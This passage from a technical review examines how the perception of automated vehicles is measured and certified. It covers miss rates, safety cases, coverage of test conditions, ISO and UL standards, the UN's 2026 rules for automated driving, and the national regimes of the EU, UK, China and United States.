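### Harmless and dangerous misses

Mean average precision (mAP) gives every labelled object of a class the same weight. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, each missed pedestrian lowers recall by 0.1 percentage points, whether the person is walking behind a fence 45 metres away or standing in the car's lane. A detector that misses 100 people, all far from the road, has a recall of 90%. Another that misses 50, including five in the lane ahead, has a recall of 95%.

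Averaging over classes can also hide a drop in performance on one of them. nuScenes has ten classes, and its mean average precision (mAP) counts traffic cones as much as pedestrians. If a new version of a detector gains 20 points of average precision on cones, loses 10 on pedestrians, and doesn't change on the other classes, its mAP rises by one point. Average precision also covers a range of confidence thresholds, but a car in traffic has to use a particular one.

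Scores can also count useful detections as errors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows a case in which a detector found a pedestrian but drew a box much larger than the person. The overlap with the correct box was 40%, below the required 50%, so the test recorded a false detection. If the person had been in the car's path, braking would have been the right response.

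Salay and colleagues replace the general score with separate measurements for each dangerous situation. For a stopped car ahead, for example, they use only frames with a car ahead and count only whether the detector finds that car. Having many figures makes it harder to rank detectors, but each figure relates to a specific way of crashing.

### From a miss rate to a crash rate

A company can use such measurements as evidence of safety by putting them into a safety case, a structured argument that breaks the claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe in this use" into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one. Whether the law requires a safety case depends on the country. The template by Salay and colleagues divides a limit on crashes among dangerous scenarios and conditions, and reserves a share for scenarios that the analysis has overlooked. For each condition,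 such as rain or crowding, engineers write a formula that connects the dangerous sequence of errors to the error rate in single frames. They then measure that rate on suitable frames and add a margin for sampling error.

The share for overlooked scenarios is hard to set. Salay and colleagues mention a list of pre-crash scenarios from the US regulator that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. But that list describes crashes involving human drivers, and a self-driving car may crash in ways that people don't.

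The formula that relates errors in single frames to errors over a sequence depends on what causes the errors. Errors in the measured position of an oncoming car may be independent from frame to frame if rain causes them, but they recur in every frame if the car's reflective surface causes them.

Salay and colleagues applied the template to PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The longest approach lasts 55 frames, and a crash requires the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames. They treated any approach with that many misses as a crash, even if the misses were scattered. Crowded scenes are those with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

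| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0011% | 0.0089% |

The total is 0.01%, or one dangerous approach in 10,000. If there is an approach every 500 metres, the limit is one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. US drivers have one reported crash in about 850,000 kilometres, based on Kalra and Paddock's figures. The test data also came entirely from clear summer days in and around one German city, and the result covers only one type of crash.

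Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk, although the detector missed fewer cars in them, because the sample includes only 67 crowded frames. With so few frames, the confidence margin more than doubles the miss rate, and the requirement of 14 misses magnifies the difference. If the true rate were the observed 4.5%, a dangerous approach in crowded scenes would be about 20,000 times less likely. The calculation is therefore useful for deciding what to test next, because a few hundred more crowded frames would probably reduce the limit more than a better detector would.

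The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. In the extreme case, where every miss comes from a car that the detector never recognises, the 5.2% miss rate would make one approach in 19 dangerous, or one every 10 kilometres. The same single-frame miss rate is therefore compatible with crash rates that differ by a factor of 500 or more.

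### A crash rate that doesn't add up

Salvi and colleagues used the same template in their 2025 study of a monitor with readable rules. Their calculation for a stopped car ahead is

0.23 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 0.0005

The first number is the "misperception occurrence rate" under the conditions in which the detector is considered reliable. The second is how often the vehicle approaches a stopped car. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, the vehicle moves 1.11 metres per frame, so with one stopped car every 500 metres it makes 1.11/500 = 0.0022 approaches per frame. The third is the probability that a dangerous misperception leads to a crash, which is assumed to be 1.

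The units are consistent only if 0.23 is the probability that an approach ends in a crash. Multiplying approaches per frame by crashes per approach then gives 0.0005 crashes per frame. That is about 18 per hour, or one every 2.2 kilometres, which is too many for any car to be put on the road.

But 0.23 is a rate per image, measured on single photographs, and a crash in the scenario takes 14 consecutive misses. The calculation leaves out the formula that should connect the per-image rate to the probability of 14 misses in a row.

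The same miss rate can imply very different levels of danger, depending on the assumptions added to it. Suppose the miss rate is 0.23 and misses are independent. If any 14 misses in 55 frames are dangerous, as in the original example, about 40% of approaches are dangerous. If the 14 misses must be consecutive, the figure is about 4 in 100 million. Real misses are partly correlated, so the actual figure could only be found from recorded sequences, and the dataset consists of separate photographs.

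The 0.23 figure is doubtful. Salvi and colleagues classed a miss as hazardous in only about 0.5% of the validation images. Using 0.005 would mean one crash in 100 kilometres under the same assumptions. Margins for sampling error may explain part of the gap, but a factor of 46 is too large to leave unexplained. Salvi and colleagues leave a human safety expert to judge whether the result is acceptable, but the expert would first have to find out what the 0.23 measures.

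### A braking system that passed its tests

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, including all of the evidence and software. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects on a collision course, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects objects unlike those in the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

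The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no dirt on the sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this small domain, AMLAS, the method the group followed, requires 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

The table shows three of the requirements and the results on nearly 209,000 simulated images that the developers had not used in training.

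| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m: at most 0.1 per 100 images | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system needed the anomaly detector to meet the limit on false detections, but the detector also rejected many real pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement. However, they compared the result for the last requirement with a limit of 3%, although they had written that requirement as success in 99% of sequences. By the 99% standard, neither version of the system passes all three tests.

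The limits also come mainly from earlier publications, not from a target for crashes. The requirement on five-frame sequences does restrict consecutive misses, but the safety case does not convert any of the limits into a number of people hit.

In the complete system tests, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and it ignored all the simple shapes in the 13 scenarios designed to provoke needless braking. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the pedestrian scenarios. Perception was perfect in both, but the car was too close to stop. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed before the impact.

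The anomaly detector at first examined the whole image, and it showed promise at recognising nightfall or heavy fog. But it couldn't tell a cone from a pedestrian, because the background dominated the result. The group therefore restricted it to the area around each detected object. This solved the problem with cones but removed a possible warning that the car had left its operational design domain (ODD).

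Safety cases for newer systems are further from providing such numbers. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents argument templates for models that combine camera images, language and driving. One goal in its example is that the system processes camera information properly, which engineers could test only after specifying the conditions and the permitted error rate. The templates mainly address a different hazard, passengers who give the car dangerous instructions.

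### Which conditions have any evidence?

Situation coverage measures how much of the operational design domain a set of tests has reached. Engineers list the factors that can vary, divide each into a few states and make a grid of the combinations. Coverage is the share of cells that at least one test has reached. Coverage complements a miss rate, which doesn't show whether the tests included a particular combination, such as a scratched lens at night.

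The five tables of camera faults by Shahbeigi and colleagues are grids of this kind. They have 252 cells in total if each grid is tested separately, and about 80 million if all combinations are tested. Showing that the miss rate in one cell is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases without a miss. Covering every cell would therefore take roughly 750,000 cases for the separate grids and 240 billion for the combined one.

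Testers usually cover every pair of settings rather than every full combination. Borg and colleagues chose 25 of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios so that every pair of settings, such as a child and a fast car, appeared at least once. This finds failures that depend on two settings, but it can miss those that need three. Testing a combination only once also gives almost no information about how often the system fails under it.

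A grid can contain only the factors that someone has thought of. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave out reflections that produce ghost objects and faults that only slow down or drop camera frames, because these don't change the content of an image. Yet losing a second of video is serious for a moving car. Full coverage of a grid therefore doesn't cover what Patel and colleagues describe as unknown hazardous scenarios.

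*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, August 2026) proposes a way to choose tests that takes fewer resources. The protocol divides a dataset into "risk slices", such as night scenes or pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. A language model suggests the slices, and engineers review them. Each slice gets a weight that rises with the severity of a miss, the frequency of the condition, the difficulty of detection and the danger that people trust the system too much. An image's priority is the sum of its slices' weights, and testers examine the highest-priority images first.

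Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, ranked 1,000 street images and selected 200. Of these, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in at least one risk slice, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images. Most of this roughly threefold difference follows from the definition of a critical failure, which excludes any image outside all slices, however many pedestrians the detector misses in it. Because 634 of the 1,000 images were outside all slices, a random selection could be expected to score at most about 37%. Of the randomly selected images that were in a slice, about 93% contained a miss.

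The protocol may also leave out the worst failures. It uses the detector's own output to find images with hidden, distant or crowded pedestrians, so it can't select an image in which the detector finds nobody. This probably explains why the detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the supposedly harder selection (87.3%) than in the random one (95.5%). Hüger acknowledges that selection and evaluation are linked, and presents the results as a measure of the audit's productivity rather than the detector's robustness.

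The dataset had just two night images and three with glare, and the selection included both night images but none with glare. Hüger also gave glare a lower weight, partly because it was rare in the sample. This makes testers less likely to examine a condition they already know little about. The most useful part of the protocol is its rule that testers publish the result for each slice and state where there is too little evidence to draw a conclusion, as is the case here for both night and glare.

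### What a benchmark can prove

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that benchmarks are useful for finding weaknesses early, comparing designs and refuting false claims, and that nobody should expect them to prove safety.

Refuting a claim takes much less data than supporting it. Suppose a company says its detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 when visibility is 100 metres. Supporting this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent cases without a miss. But two misses in 1,000 cases are enough to reject it, because a detector that met the claim would have a less than 0.5% chance of missing two or more. If the fog in these cases is simulated, the rejection holds only if it is no harsher than real fog.

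A single benchmark run can reveal some failures with little need for statistics. BEVFusion's score fell to zero without lidar, which showed that its cameras could not serve as a backup. An engineer can discover this in an afternoon, before anyone builds a car around the detector. Testing also showed that small errors in correcting for the car's own motion caused large losses in performance, a weakness that engineers might otherwise have discovered only after a fleet drove on rough roads.

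Comparing two designs also takes fewer test cases than making an absolute claim about one, because both detectors process the same scenes. The comparison is still reliable only if the weights and errors are well chosen, as the example of detectors A and B shows.

Benchmark developers could make their results more useful for safety cases without collecting new data. The template by Salay and colleagues requires miss rates for objects in the car's path, broken down by condition and distance, and the lengths of runs of consecutive misses. Any benchmark built on video with labelled tracks already contains this information, but averaging it into a single score removes it.

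## What do standards and regulators require?

Some of the main safety standards and the new United Nations rules on automated driving set numerical requirements, such as a minimum detection distance. Others prescribe a process for finding and reducing risks, or require the manufacturer to argue from evidence that the vehicle is safe. None requires a score on a robustness benchmark. Numerical requirements are common for broken parts but rare for fog, glare and dirt.

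### Four industry standards

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, sets the most numerical targets. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could prevent it. At level D, the strictest, the usual target is that random hardware faults create the hazard fewer than ten times per billion hours. The design should also detect or tolerate at least 99% of the faults that could create the hazard directly. For example, if the relevant parts of a camera and its computer develop 500 such faults per billion hours, 99% coverage leaves five, which is within the limit.

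The car also has to respond to a fault before the fault leads to the hazard, which gives it 1.4 seconds in the stopped-car scenario that Salvi and colleagues used. Fog doesn't count towards any of these figures because it doesn't break the hardware. A camera that can't detect pedestrians in fog can therefore meet the hardware targets for level D.

ISO 21448 prescribes a process for handling conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a low sun. Developers list these conditions, choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum crash rate, and work out how much testing would support it. They then test the known conditions, search for unknown ones and keep monitoring after launch. The standard discusses ways to choose the criterion but doesn't fix its value, so two companies could both follow it while one allows a certain type of crash once in a million hours and the other once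 in 10 million. The first would need about 3 million test hours without such a crash, and the second about 30 million.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. Developers derive requirements for a neural network from the vehicle's safety requirements, specify the training and test data, analyse the network's errors and assemble an assurance argument. The data have to represent the conditions of use, so developers of cars meant to drive in fog need foggy data. But the document sets no minimum number of foggy images or minimum detection score.

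UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address. Developers can leave out listed items if they explain why. An assessor can therefore ask why a safety case doesn't mention ice on the lidar, for example. Developers also have to track indicators that show whether their assumptions hold on the road, such as the share of missed pedestrians that a monitor catches. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for perception, and none of the four standards is law by itself.

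### A regulation with a minimum sensing range

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. Governments adopted it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and extended it to 130 km/h in 2022. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the sensors can detect other road users, and this range must meet a minimum that depends on the system's maximum speed. The last two columns of the table apply the stopping formula with a delay of half a second.

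| Maximum speed | Minimum range ahead | Braking needed to stop within it | Highest speed for stopping within it on a slippery road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 3.7 m/s² | 55 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 5.1 m/s² | 63 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 5.1 m/s² | 78 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.9 m/s² | 103 km/h |

The minimum range is long enough for a car to stop with firm braking on a dry road, but on a slippery road it is too short at all four speeds unless the car slows down.

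The drafters recognised that no system can reach the minimum range in all conditions. The system therefore needs strategies to detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, handing back control or refusing to activate. The manufacturer describes these strategies, and the approval authority assesses them. The manufacturer must also show that ageing won't reduce the range below the minimum, and that a single perception error that occurs with no broken part won't cause a hazardous event.

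Regulation 157 sets a numerical requirement for good visibility, but for bad visibility it requires a process instead. It doesn't specify how far away the sensors must detect a pedestrian when visibility is 100 metres, and the track tests take place in conditions that allow the system to be active. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins to stop no sooner than ten seconds after the request, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

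### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted two parallel texts for systems that perform the entire driving task. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before they go on sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

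The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria, according to the session report in *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Overall, the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

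Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's clauses on testing. Foretellix sells software that measures test coverage, so it benefits from strict coverage rules. Under these clauses, the manufacturer's scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations, situations that require a fallback, conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD), and failures, such as a sensor fault that compromises the system's ability to drive. The manufacturer must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".

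The regulation therefore requires a number but lets the manufacturer choose it. For example, a company that ran one test for each of the 252 cells in the camera-fault tables by Shahbeigi and colleagues would cover 100% of the tables taken separately, but only about 0.0003% of the 80 million combinations. An assessor would have to decide which of these figures describes "reasonable" coverage.

The texts distinguish features that can ask a person in the vehicle to take over from features that can't. After leaving their operational design domain (ODD), both types have to aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, according to a paper by the engineering society SAE that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. In fog, this duty helps only if the car detects that its perception has degraded.

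In a fallback, the car has to reach a state called a mitigated risk condition. In May 2026, drafters proposed a deceleration of 4 m/s² for a table on fallback in GTR 26, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records. The working party later adopted the amendments in revised form. If the figure is a ceiling, as in Regulation 157, the car stops more gently for passengers and following traffic but takes longer. With 1.5 seconds for detection and response, a car at 100 km/h needs about 138 metres to stop at 4 m/s² and 106 metres at 6 m/s². The car would still need to brake harder for an obstacle it detects while stopping.

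**Simulation.** Manufacturers have to combine virtual, track and road tests, and assessors judge the coverage of all three together. Simulated fog can therefore make up for a lack of fog in the road tests if the simulator meets what UN News calls "strict credibility criteria". These criteria will probably be hard to meet for weather, because the toolkits compared in *S2R-Bench* gave widely different results even for light snow. A manufacturer would have to show which simulator, if any, reproduces the errors of its own sensors.

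**Monitoring in service.** After launch, manufacturers have to report certain events, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. SAE argued in April 2026 that the text requires no report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The drafters of the guidance then removed its provisions on the choice of stopping place. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they deferred the case of a car that stops and contributes to a collision before it moves again. This case could arise when a fallback leaves a car stopped in a foggy lane.

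Vehicles also need a data recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to GTR 26 requires vehicles to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators could use these images to check whether glare or dirt had affected the camera.

### Guidance and unfinished provisions

A guidance document explains how to interpret the two texts and what evidence to provide, including evidence that simulations are credible. It creates no new obligations. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved it in September 2026 and sent it to WP.29 for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

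A revision from November clarifies that a system can combine its sensor data with other information, such as a map, and still count as driving in "real time" (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that also follows the UN work). A map can help when snow hides the lane markings, but it can't show where pedestrians are.

Papers for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, show how much remains open:

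- The European Commission reviewed the testing provisions and listed items that the original texts had not addressed or that need more work, including how to test whether a safety case is suitable.
- The UK found requirements without any matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions without a matching requirement.
- The UK also noted that the texts don't cover reactivation after a fault has cleared. A car whose blocked camera is clean again is one example.
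- Japan asked whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect and their failures hard to reproduce.
- Canada proposed naming possible resting positions (in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space) and requiring the system to select one.

The Commission also wants manufacturers to report leading indicators, which record risky events before anyone is hurt. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the car calculates such an indicator from its own perception, it won't record a near miss with anything it fails to detect, such as a cyclist in fog.

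Seven parties, including the EU, China and the United States, have proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. The new drafting group plans to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026.

### The EU, the UK, China and the United States

| | Before vehicles enter service | Safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority approves the vehicle type | No unreasonable risk, with an indicative fatality rate |
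| UK | The government authorises the vehicle | A careful and competent human driver |
| China | Authorities review the company and its safety file, and a third party tests the vehicle | A competent and attentive human driver |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards | None specific to automated driving yet |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer has to define measurable ODD boundaries, and the system has to recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog and poor light. The 2022 text also suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for the whole vehicle, though manufacturers can use another measure if they justify it. Supporting this figure with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. At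 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times the distance Waymo has driven without a human driver.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is coming into force in stages, sets the benchmark in law. It specifies no detection distances and leaves the details to a statement of safety principles and to regulations. The Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and makes it an offence for the company to withhold or falsify information relevant to safety.

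China's new standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes three checks: a review of the company, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on roads. The third-party tests follow companion standards. If a Level 3 driver doesn't take over, the car must try to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

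*Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (Ian, 2026) reports that the standard's final draft prescribed no sensors, despite rumours that it would require lidar. A camera-only car can therefore qualify if it passes the tests. New Jersey's bill takes the opposite approach. China's voluntary 2024 standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), required "reasonable control strategies" for degraded perception, but a note explained that degradation generally meant ageing of the sensor, which is only a small part of the problem.

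Some Chinese cities regulate what happens after a fallback. In Shanghai, staff must reach an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. NHTSA sets federal standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, and the agency can investigate safety defects and order recalls. Because a vehicle can meet every standard and still have a defect, NHTSA can act against a system that fails in fog even without a rule on fog, as in its investigation of Tesla. However, it usually acts after crashes have happened.

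Companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). From June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The reports don't include the number of miles driven in each type of weather, so they can't show how much fog or glare raises the risk of a crash.

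On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and test methods, and is accepting comments until July 2027. Its vote for GTR 26 doesn't make that text US law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that use the global regulations are expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of a new one, or to explain why they can't.

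NHTSA has proposed to exempt automated vehicles without manual controls from the standards for defrosting and wiping the windscreen. Those standards protect a human driver's view, so the exemption makes sense if nobody needs to look through the windscreen. But it could leave a gap, because no federal standard yet requires manufacturers to keep the cameras and lidar clear.

California, which issues its own permits, is changing what companies report from tests. They used to report every time a test driver switched off the system or took over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* replaces this with reports of system failures that affect driving and lead the test driver to take over. This removes many harmless events but makes the reports depend on the driver noticing the failure.

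### Fixed tests or safety cases?

Regulators disagree more about what evidence to demand than about the goal. A fixed test specifies the conditions and the pass mark in advance, such as detecting a pedestrian at 46 metres. With a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the claims and the evidence, and an assessor decides whether they are convincing. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the UN's choice as a framework without a single clear-cut performance metric.

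The best argument for fixed tests is that anyone can compare the results. If two cars detect the same dummy at 50 and 90 metres, a buyer or a court can see which performed better without access to the companies' files. Safety cases usually contain trade secrets, so outsiders have to trust the assessor. Fixed limits are also easier to enforce. A car with a detection range of 40 metres fails a 46-metre minimum, whereas a company can dispute whether its coverage of fog is "reasonable".

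US law strengthens this argument. A federal vehicle standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. NHTSA could probably require a company to have a safety management system more easily than it could write a requirement for "a convincing argument" into such a standard.

The main weakness of fixed tests is their narrow coverage. A car that passes a test three times out of three could still fail up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test would reduce this uncertainty for that scenario, but not for the thousands of others. Manufacturers can also tune their software to a published test. A limit suited to one design may be wrong for another, since a delivery robot at 20 km/h doesn't need the sensing range of a lorry on a motorway.

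A company can tailor its safety case to the vehicle and its ODD. A company that operates in a foggy city has to address fog, while one that avoids fog has to show that its cars detect it in time. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supports the UN draft because it focuses on performance instead of prescribing designs (AAMVA (2026)). The same reasoning also supports some fixed tests, such as one for minimum detection range, which would set a performance requirement but leave the choice of sensors open.

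How well safety cases work depends on the assessors, who have to review files that may be thousands of pages long. They have to spot problems such as the mismatched limit in the safety case by Borg and colleagues, or the implausible crash rate that Salvi and colleagues calculated. Under Regulation 185, one country's mistake can spread because other countries recognise its approvals. Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also apply to authorities that only accept an approval, and the UK's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

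Software updates make it harder to choose between fixed tests and safety-case reviews. A retrained network may detect cyclists better in sunshine but worse in rain. A fixed set of tests is quick to repeat after each update but may miss the change, while reviewing the whole safety case each time could delay useful improvements. The Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data and its changes to models, without requiring a new approval for each model update. That would keep updates fast, but authorities would rely even more on the company's own tests.

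Regulators can both audit a manufacturer's safety file and test the vehicle. China combines the audit with mandatory third-party tests, and the UN texts allow authorities to confirm a manufacturer's claims on a track. Tests under abnormal sensor conditions are difficult to reproduce. A laboratory can set up the same dummy at the same distance every time, but testing against a fixed limit in fog also requires fog of the same density and droplet size, or a simulation that assessors have checked against real fog. NHTSA will face this problem if its performance requirements cover poor visibility.
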